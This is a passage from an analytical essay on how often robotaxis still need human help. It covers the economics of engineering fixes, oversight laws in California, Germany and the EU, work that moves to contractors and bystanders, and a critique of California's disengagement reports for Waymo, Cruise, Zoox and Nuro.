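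How much this helps depends on how many situation types each lesson covers. Suppose that whenever a car meets one type, engineers also settle the rest of a group of g equally rare types. The group comes up g times as often as any one of its members, so the fleet finds it g times sooner. By the formula, a fleet that has driven n miles then has the intervention rate it would otherwise have had after g × n miles. If each lesson covers 100 types, this lowers the rate as much as driving 100 times as many miles would.

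At k = 0.5 such a gain would cut the rate tenfold, and at k = 0.8 by about 60%. Either improvement would be large but would happen only once, and afterwards the rate would fall with further driving as slowly as before. It would fall faster only if lessons applied to more situations as the remaining situations became rarer. General-purpose models might make that possible if they get better each year at reasoning about unfamiliar scenes, regardless of how far the fleet drives.

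Developers also don't have to wait for rare events to happen on the road. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* acknowledges that collecting more driving data brings diminishing returns, and proposes finding the failures that matter most and training against them. In the formula, how often engineers practise a situation would then no longer depend on how often it happens on the road. Koopman said in 2018 that using recorded data to imagine new classes of unusual event would help. But he also noted that simulators and closed test tracks test only what somebody has thought of, and he now expects that artificially generated training data will help but won't be enough.

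His current forecast is that acceptable handling of edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He thinks the industry has in effect admitted defeat by employing remote assistants, but the history of lift operators makes that inference doubtful. A better argument is that cars have to recognise when they need help. Koopman says that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations missing from their training. A fleet might then request less help because its cars carry on when they should request it. A low rate of requests would be good news only if collisions and other errors were also falling.

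### When another fix costs more than it saves

A company doesn't have to reach the limits of its software before it stops improving it. Let E be the cost of an engineering project, Δr the fall in interventions per mile that it brings, M the miles that the fleet will drive while the improvement remains useful, and c the cost of one intervention. On cost alone, the company should leave the interventions in place when

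E > Δr × M × c

Suppose that answering a car's request for help costs $1, and that a project to reduce these requests costs $200,000. If the fleet will drive 200 million miles, the project pays for itself only if it prevents at least one request per 1,000 miles. If each failure instead strands a car that costs $200 to retrieve, the project only has to prevent one failure per 200,000 miles. A company trying to minimize costs would therefore eliminate strandings long before it eliminated routine questions to staff, such as those about traffic cones.

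In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, responded on Hacker News to a New York Times report about the company's remote staff. He wrote that cars received help 2–4% of the time and that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. He added that human review was useful in certain situations.

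The arithmetic makes this plausible. If an hour of staff time costs $40, replacing a full-time driver with someone who helps 3% of the time cuts the labour cost of an hour's driving from $40 to $1.20, not counting the time remote staff spend waiting. Removing the remaining help would save at most another $1.20. But Vogt was defending his company in public, about a month after it grounded its fleet following a collision, so he had reason to present its dependence on people as a choice.

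Adams had reached a similar conclusion about IBM's customers in 1984. He found that most of the benefit of repairs came from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults early in a product's life. Once customers had together used the code for some hundreds of months, the typical customer did better to wait for a problem than to install repairs in advance, because installing a repair takes work and can introduce new faults. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* notes that large technology companies do very well with software that is "absolutely packed with bugs".

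The optimists' best reply is that M is growing. A fleet that drives ten times as far can justify a fix that removes a tenth as many interventions per mile. With a long tail of k = 0.5, a fleet 100 times larger could justify fixing types 100 times rarer. The rate left after all the worthwhile fixes would be ten times lower, but the total number of interventions would be ten times higher. Cost alone therefore sets no permanent floor under a growing company's rate, though a falling rate doesn't guarantee that the company can do without operators.

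The value of c can also change. Cheaper remote labour lowers it, which weakens the case for engineering. But if the car is blocking a street, the operator's wage is only part of c. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new powers to limit a company's fleet size, speeds and locations for public safety. A company that fears such limits may pay for fixes that savings on wages alone wouldn't justify. Retraining can also remove many types of request at once, so that spending E fixes far more than a single fault.

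### Laws that keep people available

Some duties apply no matter how rarely the software needs help. California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect in later months. They set qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. They also require companies to respond to police, firefighters and other emergency workers within 30 seconds over a two-way link.

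Training standards restrict who may do remote work but do not require a company to do any particular amount of it. The 30-second limit is closer to a staffing requirement, because a company can hardly meet it without someone on duty at all hours. Local officials can also order a company to clear an emergency zone, and it must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes, but software could pass on that order without human help.

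California's strictest requirement for human attention applies to newcomers. Before testing without a driver, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver for light vehicles, or 500,000 miles for heavy ones. Under the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the safety driver must watch the road, the vehicle and the driving system, and be able to take over immediately. At 25 mph, 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours of continuous supervision.

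Since a 2021 amendment, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a human "technical supervisor" for each vehicle with an autonomous driving function. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it can't continue by itself. Supervisors must be able to respond, but they don't have to watch the road all the time. A vehicle that never got stuck would therefore still need a supervisor, but that person might have nothing to do.

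The European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, which includes being able to override or stop them. The requirement was originally due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. Article 14 mainly covers systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education. It doesn't bind robotaxis directly, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's separate legislation on vehicle approval.

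A requirement to have someone available needn't keep staff time per mile high. One post staffed day and night takes 525,600 minutes a year. Spread over 200 million miles, that is about 26 minutes per 10,000 miles, and over two billion miles it is about 2.6. But if a law required one person for every 20 cars, and the cars averaged 25 mph, the time would stay at 1,200 minutes per 10,000 miles however large the fleet became.

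Optimists can add that lawmakers relax requirements for human oversight once they trust a technology. California already lets a company remove its safety driver after enough testing. The law is therefore a weak guide to what the software can do, and a legal minimum for human involvement could disappear without any technical advance. Legislators could also raise that minimum after a serious accident.

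Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires one kind of human check however well the system performs. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another bodily feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes without reducing the number of matches they have to check.

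## The case that human work moves instead of disappearing

A company's intervention rate can fall to nearly zero while people elsewhere still work to keep the service running. A taxi driver not only drives but also shuts doors that passengers leave open and wipes the seats after spills. When there is no driver, someone else has to do these chores, along with new ones such as responding to the car's requests for guidance. People who see automation this way doubt that fewer interventions mean less human work.

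### The tasks left over

The classic account is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on the operators of automated industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer "cannot think how to automate". The remaining tasks, which nobody would have chosen as a job, are usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder.

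Operators' skills fade without use, yet they take over just when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. An operator who is out of practice overshoots and then has to correct the correction, where an experienced one would make a few smooth adjustments. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act quickly on an alarm has no time for that.

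Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it, and someone must then notice if the alarm breaks. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need an operator, may require the most spending on operator training. In that case, people spend less time intervening and more time preparing to intervene.

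Her argument fits robotaxis only in part. Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars, and requests from the whole fleet go to a shared pool of staff, so each worker gets far more practice than the operator of one reliable machine would. But they still get little real practice at rare tasks. As of February 2026, for example, staff had used Waymo's tool for creeping out of a fast lane only in training.

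Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would never acquire. Aurora may face this problem with its driverless trucks, because future remote assistants may never have driven a truck. According to Interiano, the company has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers as remote assistants, but it requires only an ordinary driving licence for the job.

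### Automation's last mile

Bainbridge described what remains after engineers automate a job. In *Ghost Work* (2019), anthropologist Mary Gray and computer scientist Siddharth Suri argue that automation also keeps creating jobs. They spent five years studying people in the United States and India who do small paid tasks behind services that look automatic.

Gray and Suri give the example of an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. The app's software can't match his new selfie to the photo on file, so it suspends his account and sends both pictures to a worker who may be in Hyderabad. That worker has a few moments to decide whether they show the same man, while the passenger waits, unaware of the check. Gray and Suri say that such checks decided one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or about 13,000 a day.

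Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do "the last mile". Workers fill the gap, and their answers help to train the software. Once the software can do the task, engineers give the workers another that it can't do yet. New technology also creates demands that nobody had before. For example, social media companies needed large numbers of people to judge posts only after the web became mainstream. Gray and Suri describe the "paradox of automation's last mile" this way: "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans".

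"Always" is stronger than Gray and Suri's evidence. They interviewed more than 200 people and surveyed thousands, which shows that this work exists and that companies often hide it, but not that the supply of new tasks will never run out. They themselves say only that we can't be sure the last mile will ever be completed. They also had no reliable count of the workers. The estimates they cite for on-demand work in general range from 1.25 million people in the United States to roughly 20 million, depending on what the researchers included.

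The Uber check also shows that a new task can add very little work. If it takes 30 seconds and one pickup in 100 needs it, it adds an average of 0.3 seconds of human labour per pickup. It also isn't clear that the task moved from somewhere else, since a traditional taxi firm is unlikely to have compared photographs of its drivers before each ride. Gray and Suri's paradox could hold forever, with new tasks appearing every year, even while the human time needed per ride kept falling.

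### From the driver's seat to the street

In robotaxis, the work has moved from the safety driver to an in-car monitor, who watches the ride but doesn't have to sit at the wheel, and then to remote assistants. Retrieval crews, police and firefighters deal with cars that remote staff can't get moving. Companies can repeat earlier stages. In July 2026, Waymo was testing its software in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with an "autonomous specialist" on board, years after it had begun carrying passengers without one (Waymo, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis still had a monitor in every car in early 2026, according to TechSpot.

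Remote assistants have taken over only some of the driver's duties. Waymo has about 70 of them on duty at a time, and the most senior also deal with collisions, talk to police and arrange towing. They can't push a car, and The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* reports that Waymo has brought in a towing company for cars that lose power on the road.

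Public employees sometimes move stuck robotaxis before the company's own workers arrive. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases, and San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least two during the city's blackout in December 2025. City officials said at a hearing in March 2026 that removing the cars was not their responsibility, and Waymo agreed that the city's emergency crews were doing too much of it. In a statement quoted by Futurism, Waymo said that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it did not want this to become "the default".

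These rescues can be quick. By Waymo's account in Axios, the police officer in Austin who drove one of its cars into a parking garage was done in under three minutes. Training probably takes far more of public employees' time. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, up from an earlier figure of more than 8,500. It doesn't say how long a session lasts, but if each person trained for an hour, the training took as much time as 700,000 three-minute rescues.

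Only some depot work has moved from drivers to other people. "Humans are still rotating those tires," Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said, according to Fortune (2026), but people rotated the tyres of ordinary taxis too, so that work hasn't moved from the driver to anyone. Cleaning often has moved, since Lyft drivers usually clean their own cars. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. Waymo was already hiring people for vehicle maintenance, fleet logistics and round-the-clock rider support in 2018, according to its *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018).

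Some gig workers are paid to close the doors of Waymo's driverless cars, which can't leave if a passenger has left one ajar. In early 2026 a delivery worker in Atlanta posted a screenshot of one such offer. Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash confirmed a pilot programme in a joint statement to 404 Media, reported in *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*. Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, gives the Atlanta offer as $6.25 plus $5 on completion. Workers in Los Angeles, who get such jobs through a towing app, reported earning up to $24 and sometimes spending an hour looking for the car.

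Neither company has said how often this happens, beyond calling it rare. If passengers left a door open once in 1,000 trips and each job took half an hour, 400,000 trips a week would require 200 hours of work, or less than two seconds per trip. Euronews' *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026) reports that the companies expect future vehicles to have automated doors, so the job may not last.

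### Where the work goes unrecorded

When a driverless car's door is left open, another worker has to close it, which used to be the driver's job. Work can also move to another time, as when people prepare data in advance or check results afterwards, or to customers and bystanders, who do it unpaid. Each of these shifts shows up in different records.

The best evidence of work that has passed to another worker would be contractors' timesheets, towing invoices, job logs from gig-work apps, and dispatch logs from police and fire services. California's disengagement reports missed all of this work because they covered only takeovers during testing. Counts of a company's employees also miss much of it. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Waymo have?* estimates that Waymo's own workforce grew from 2,348 in 2025 to 3,375 in 2026. That estimate would not include the San Francisco depot worker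 whom Reist interviewed, because a contractor, Transdev, manages the depot, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. Waymo also uses outside vendors to supervise its remote assistants in the Philippines.

A rate that counts only live help, such as requests per mile, misses work that has moved to another time. Gray and Suri describe a man who labelled pictures of "camelback" couches so that a search engine could learn to recognise them. He did this long before anyone typed in the word. Other work happens afterwards. Aurora reviews recordings of its remote assistance sessions to improve its product, and a programmer may read an AI agent's code the day after the agent wrote it. Counting this work would require data on the hours that labelling firms and reviewers spent on each version of the system.

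Whether such work matters in the long run depends on whether it recurs:

human minutes per trip = F / N + v

Here F is the work people do once, N is the number of trips that benefit from it, and v is the work each trip adds. If labelling took 100,000 hours and served 20 million trips, it would add 0.3 minutes per trip, and that figure would fall as the fleet made more trips. A one-minute check after every trip would still add one minute per trip, however many trips the fleet made.

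Customers' work is the hardest to find because no payroll includes it. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, measured it at American petrol stations. The share of stations with self-service pumps rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% in 1997. Using census records for individual stations from 1977 to 1992, they found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service ones. Drivers did the pumping instead, so official figures overstated the stations' productivity gains.

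Robotaxi passengers do a little of the driver's old work when they shut the door themselves. Bystanders can lose time too, as when an ambulance in Austin had to detour around a stopped robotaxi. Passenger surveys, emergency services' logs and traffic cameras could help measure this time, but the measure "human minutes per unit of work" leaves it out because it counts only staff time. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

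### Adding up the hours

Even a long list of new jobs doesn't show that the amount of work has stayed the same. Basker and colleagues note that self-service petrol stations may have saved labour even counting customers' effort, because attendants no longer stood idle between cars. Lift passengers took over part of the operator's job by pressing a button, which takes a second. To show that work has moved without shrinking, someone would have to compare the total human time per trip, or per tank of petrol, before and after the change.

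The best figures on total staffing come from underground railways. Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, collected data on 23 lines through questionnaires and interviews with operators. They found that trains that can run with no staff on board could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%, though wage bills might fall by less if the remaining staff earned more. Many staff would still be needed, but much of the work would disappear instead of moving elsewhere. The estimate is rough, because automated lines are often newer and may need fewer people for other reasons.

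Some of the remaining staff do work that the trains don't technically need. The Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their performance, reports that some lines that could run unattended still keep an attendant on every train, for example to help passengers.

The US Air Force's drones are remotely piloted, so taking the pilot out of the cockpit relocated the flying without automating most of it. The work per aircraft seems to have increased. In 2018 a US Air Force general, Steven Kwast, said that one unmanned aircraft took ten people to fly, compared with 1.5 per aircraft in a manned squadron, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The gap would be smaller per hour of flight if the drone needs several shifts of crew because it stays in the air much longer than a manned plane.

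No robotaxi company has published a comparable total, but we can estimate how large the hidden workforce would have to be from Waymo's figures for early 2026. Its cars drove about four million miles a week. At 25 mph, that is 160,000 hours of driving, or the work of 4,000 full-time drivers. Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty day and night takes about 12,000 hours a week, or roughly 300 full-time workers. For human work per mile to have stayed the same, the service would need another 3,700 people, more than one per car, in addition to the mechanics and other staff that an ordinary taxi fleet also employs.

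That seems unlikely, though Waymo's description doesn't rule it out. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company wrote of creating "thousands of jobs" across the country and "hundreds" in the cities it serves. It didn't say how many of these an ordinary taxi fleet would have needed.

Total labour per trip in 2026 may have been close to a taxi driver's if the people who build the system and the contractors are both counted. If Revelio's 3,375 employees each work 40 hours a week, they supply 135,000 hours, or about 20 minutes per trip. A driver would spend 24 minutes on ten miles at 25 mph. But much of the engineers' work belongs to F in the formula. With ten times the trips and the same staff, the employees' time per trip would drop to two minutes, while the time spent cleaning each car would stay the same unless the depots found a faster method.

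## How often drivers take over: test reports and owners' logs

The longest public record of people taking over from self-driving software comes from California. For a decade, the state required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to report their disengagements every year. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,200 miles per disengagement in the first report and almost 30,000 in the report for 2020. The figure then dropped to about 7,900, and by 2025 it had recovered only to 19,234. The driving behind these figures changed so much that they can't settle whether the disengagement rate has levelled off above zero, as it appears to have.

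### Who reported, and what they left out

Under the legal definition given by the California State Assembly, a disengagement happened when autonomous mode switched off because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". In a test car with no driver, a disengagement meant switching off the technology to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

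Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January for the year to the end of November, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). The reports covered only tests on California's public roads, at SAE Level 3 or above. They left out simulation, private roads, other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also never counted remote assistance. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

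For each disengagement, companies gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, a description and, from 2020, whether the driver or the system had started it. They didn't have to give the software version. The California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), the official form, had fields for each car's miles by month but not by type of road, so nobody can calculate separate rates for streets and freeways from it. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, found that 82% of disengagements happened on streets, but that may only be because companies mostly tested there.

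*Claims Journal* reported that people usually intervene less often on highways. But Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites an earlier study of the same state reports that found the opposite.

### Takeovers that never reached the count

Companies had a lot of freedom over what to report. Waymo (2016) told the DMV that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, yet it reported only 124 disengagements for 2016. It considered most of the others routine, such as takeovers to make the ride smoother.

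Waymo replayed takeovers in a simulator to judge which ones mattered for safety. It predicted what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, and varied the speeds, angles and timing to see whether a slightly different event would have ended badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a company's own simulator can then affect which takeovers it reports publicly. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) notes that when a simulation shows the car would have coped, some companies might report the takeover and others might not.

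The California DMV has described the rule in contradictory ways. When it adopted the definition, it said the wording was needed to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement", as quoted in Waymo's filing. In 2026, when it explained why it was dropping the reports, it said the old rule had covered any deactivation, including routine ones.

Some of the differences between companies are too large for software alone to explain. In 2017, Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements in about 1,088 miles, according to Claims Journal (2018), while Waymo reported 63 in 352,545 miles. Waymo therefore drove more than 4,000 times as far per disengagement. Apple went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, and a change in what it counted or where it tested seems more likely to explain this than a hundredfold improvement in its software.

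Outsiders could rarely check these choices from the descriptions. Ward found only 312 distinct descriptions among the 6,584 entries in the 2023 reports, because companies reused their own templates. Even short lists are open to interpretation. Of the nine disengagements Cruise reported for 2022, EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* says that in eight the driver was preventing an accident caused by someone else, while the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* attributes only four to bad driving by other people.

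An average across all companies can mislead because a single company can shift it substantially. Apple accounted for 3,194 of the 6,570 disengagements in 2023, but for only 8% of the miles driven with a safety driver. The statewide average was about 880 miles per disengagement with Apple and almost 1,600 without it, so Apple's departure alone would have raised the average by about 80% without any improvement in the cars.

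### Waymo's figures from 2015 to 2025

A single company's figures are easier to compare over time, though its counting rules may also change. Waymo has the longest useful series. Each reporting year ends in November, and the first covers 14 months.

| Reporting year | Autonomous miles with a driver | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
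| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| 2022 | – | – | 17,060 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2024 | – | – | below 19,234 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The first two rows come from Waymo's own filing, and Waymo also published the 2018 figure. The 2017 totals come from The Robot Report, the 2019 mileage from The Verge Today, and the 2020 figures from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 2022 rate comes from EnSilica. The 2025 data come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, which also reports that Waymo did better in 2025 than in 2024.

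Press reports give different figures for 2021. Techyes reported 7,200 miles per disengagement, but the rate it gives in the same sentence, 0.126 disengagements per 1,000 miles, works out to about 7,900. The 292 disengagements in 2.3 million miles reported by dot.LA also work out to about 7,900.

The fourfold improvement from 2015 to 2016 came almost entirely from a drop in handovers triggered by the cars' own fault checks. Waymo's cars run these checks constantly and hand control to the driver at once if they detect, say, a broken wire or an odd sensor reading. These handovers fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles, while takeovers that drivers made for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13.

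The same split appears over a longer period. In 2023, Waymo attributed 21 disengagements to the system (one per 175,000 miles) and 191 to drivers (one per 19,000 miles). Since 2015, system disengagements had become more than a hundred times rarer, and driver disengagements only about three times rarer. The categories are not quite the same, because the early filing sorted events by cause and the later one by whether the system or the driver acted. Still, most of Waymo's reported improvement seems to come from the system disengaging less often. The cars improved much more slowly at avoiding situations that worry a driver, although by 2023 they were also driving on harder streets.

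How often drivers take over also depends on how much they trust the car. Ward cites a study of reports up to 2020 in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. A driver who has grown used to the software may wait a second longer and find no need to act. The takeover rate would then fall with no change in the software.

The series is also noisy because the counts are small. In November 2017, Waymo had one disengagement in 30,517 miles, a better rate than in any full year, including 2020. But one fortunate month is weak evidence about the software.

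### Why Waymo's figures stopped rising

The peak in 2020 was partly due to the pandemic. Many companies shut down testing for part of the year, and Waymo drove less than half as far in California as it had in 2019. In 2021 it drove almost four times as far as in 2020, and its disengagements rose 14-fold.

Much of the new driving was in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's early tests had mostly taken place in Mountain View, a suburban city. IDTechEx, a market research firm, suspects that San Francisco's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians caused the fall. Cruise, which also tested there, said in 2017 that San Francisco was one of the hardest places to test a self-driving car. Waymo also said its tests covered different vehicles and software platforms. A new vehicle can change where the sensors sit and how the car brakes and steers, so drivers may have to take over more often at first, even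 if the software worked well in the old vehicle.

None of this explains why the rate was still below its peak four years later, when Waymo had far more experience of San Francisco. By then, the reports no longer covered most of its driving. Monthly figures from Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles companies' filings with California's utilities regulator, add up to about 61.6 million driverless service miles for Waymo from December 2024 to November 2025. That is more than 18 times the mileage used to calculate Waymo's disengagement figure for the same year.

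A company moves its driving to a deployment permit once the software can manage without a driver, and it keeps test drivers for new vehicles, new areas and unfinished software, so the miles that remained in the reports were not a random sample. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a disengagement rate generally reflects the test conditions as well as the system. In this case, improvements in the system also change the test conditions.

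Suppose a company's software becomes twice as good everywhere from one year to the next. In the first year, the company tests mostly on familiar streets. In the second, it runs a driverless service there, which it doesn't have to report, and tests only in new areas.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per takeover, familiar streets | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Miles per takeover, new areas | 5,000 | 10,000 |
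| Reported miles, familiar streets | 800,000 | 0 |
| Reported miles, new areas | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reported takeovers | 60 | 100 |
| Published miles per takeover | 16,667 | 10,000 |

The published figure gets 40% worse even though the software has improved on every street. If the company keeps moving to new areas as soon as it masters the old ones, the figure could stay flat for years.

This doesn't prove that Waymo's software improved after 2020, because the rate would also have stayed flat if the software had stopped improving and the tests had stayed the same. Better evidence of progress is that Waymo now drives tens of millions of miles a year in California with nobody at the wheel, which it did not do in 2020, though remote staff still help the cars.

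The state's totals also depend on which companies are testing. According to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), test mileage halved from about 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. Cruise had driven 2.6 million test miles in 2023 before it lost its permits, equal to more than half of the drop. Over the same year, Waymo's monthly driverless trips rose from about 73,000 to more than 500,000.

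### Cruise, Zoox and Nuro

Cruise, which General Motors owned, and Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, both improved faster than Waymo in the reports. In selected years, their miles per disengagement were:

| Reporting year | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,214 | 160 |
| 2018 | 5,205 | 1,923 |
| 2019 | 12,221 | 1,596 |
| 2020 | 28,520 | 1,627 |
| 2022 | 95,901 | 26,292 |
| 2023 | no disengagements in 583,624 miles | 177,602 |
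| 2025 | service closed | 60,682 |

On this measure, Cruise had the best record in California in 2022 and 2023. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and the service never resumed.

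One crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars were worse than others. But the record of its test drivers didn't reveal this weakness, because the car made its mistake after a collision that test drivers would rarely, if ever, have encountered. The record also didn't show how often the driverless cars needed remote help.

Even if Cruise reported every disengagement, its true rate could have been as high as Zoox's. If disengagements happen at random, a car that needs a takeover every 195,000 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of driving Cruise's 583,624 miles without one.

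Zoox's figures have the same problem. Its 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023 rests on only four disengagements, so the long-run average could be anywhere from about 69,000 to 650,000 miles (95% confidence interval). The 2025 figure rests on 20, with an interval of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Zoox may have become worse, moved to harder roads, or had a lucky year in 2023. The earlier rise from about 1,600 miles to 26,292 is too large to attribute to luck, though a change in testing or counting could have contributed.

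Nuro, which now supplies driving software to Uber, reported one disengagement per 5,034 miles in 2020, one per 2,044 in 2024 and one per 646 in 2025. The last drop is much larger than chance would explain, since disengagements rose from 103 to 244 while mileage fell by a quarter. The 2025 figure is an average, so some stretches between disengagements will have been much longer than 646 miles and others much shorter. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure backed by Uber, was therefore wrong to take it to mean that Nuro's cars "could not go 700 miles without human intervention". We also can't tell from the figure whether the software became worse or Nuro gave it harder tests.

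### A bad measure without a better rival

The companies had been complaining about disengagement reports for years. After the 2019 figures came out, Waymo said they gave no relevant insight into its software's capabilities. Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. He suggested that companies and regulators study large amounts of raw video instead.

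Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, worried that test drivers who know their company will be judged on its takeover rate might hesitate to switch the system on at a difficult moment. That would avoid a possible takeover, but the system would not be tested on the hard miles. Waymo's test drivers drove 134,047 miles by hand in 2016, about 17% of the total, and in 2019 Aurora drove only a third of its 39,729 test miles autonomously. These figures don't show that anyone avoided hard roads, because there can be good reasons to drive by hand, such as collecting data for maps.

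A simple count also gives every disengagement the same weight, even though one can be more dangerous than hundreds of precautionary takeovers. Pony.ai, for example, reported one disengagement per 10,738 miles in 2020, which was among the better results. But in October 2021, software on one of its test cars shut itself down because of tiny rounding errors, and the car crashed into a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

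These are good objections, but the companies didn't always apply them to their own good results. Waymo had said that its lower rate in 2018 showed its cars "getting better" at handling varied situations. A year after Vogt's criticism, Cruise announced that it had driven the last three months of 2020 without a reportable disengagement, and called this a tenfold improvement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies could have explained each event more fully.

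The DMV never meant the reports for comparing companies, but people used them that way because they had nothing better. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure available to the American public, and Crowe called them "the best information available". Both descriptions seem right, at least for the early years. Waymo's rise from 1,244 to 13,219 miles per disengagement between 2015 and 2019 is hard to explain without real improvement, especially as Waymo says it was seeking out more difficult places. The reports became much less useful once the best cars no longer had drivers.

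### What California counts now

The California DMV's April 2026 rules replaced disengagements with new measures, so the year to November 2025 is the last full year of disengagement data. Companies must now report mileage and three kinds of event, and the DMV plans to collect operating data monthly or quarterly instead of once a year.

The DMV counts a *system failure* when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the software from driving reliably. Precautionary takeovers no longer count. The DMV made this change after companies complained about having to report routine events, and it says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

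An *immobilisation* occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The stop doesn't count if the car drives on after remote advice. The company must report how long the car was stuck, what it tried first, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

*Hard braking* means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. It counts only where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher, which excludes many city streets. Hard braking may show that the software detected a danger late or detected one that wasn't there, but it isn't a human intervention.

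The biggest gain is that companies with deployment permits must report mileage, system failures and immobilisations too. Only the requirement to report hard braking is still limited to testing. For the first time, the state will have a count of how often the cars that do most of the driving need physical rescue. If a company's immobilisations per mile fall while its service area stays the same, that will be better evidence of progress than anything in the old reports.

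However, forecasters can't treat the new and old figures as one series, because the definition changed. If only the 21 disengagements that Waymo's system started in 2023 had met the new definition, it would have averaged about 175,000 miles per disengagement that year instead of 17,311. Some of the drivers' 191 takeovers would probably have counted too, but the example shows how a change in definition could look like a tenfold improvement.

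The new measures can also miss errors that the car doesn't detect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in autumn 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after some of them drove through construction zones. A car that drives through a construction zone without stopping or braking hard has not needed a rescue, so only a crash report, a police notice or a witness would reveal the error.

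### Tesla owners' logs

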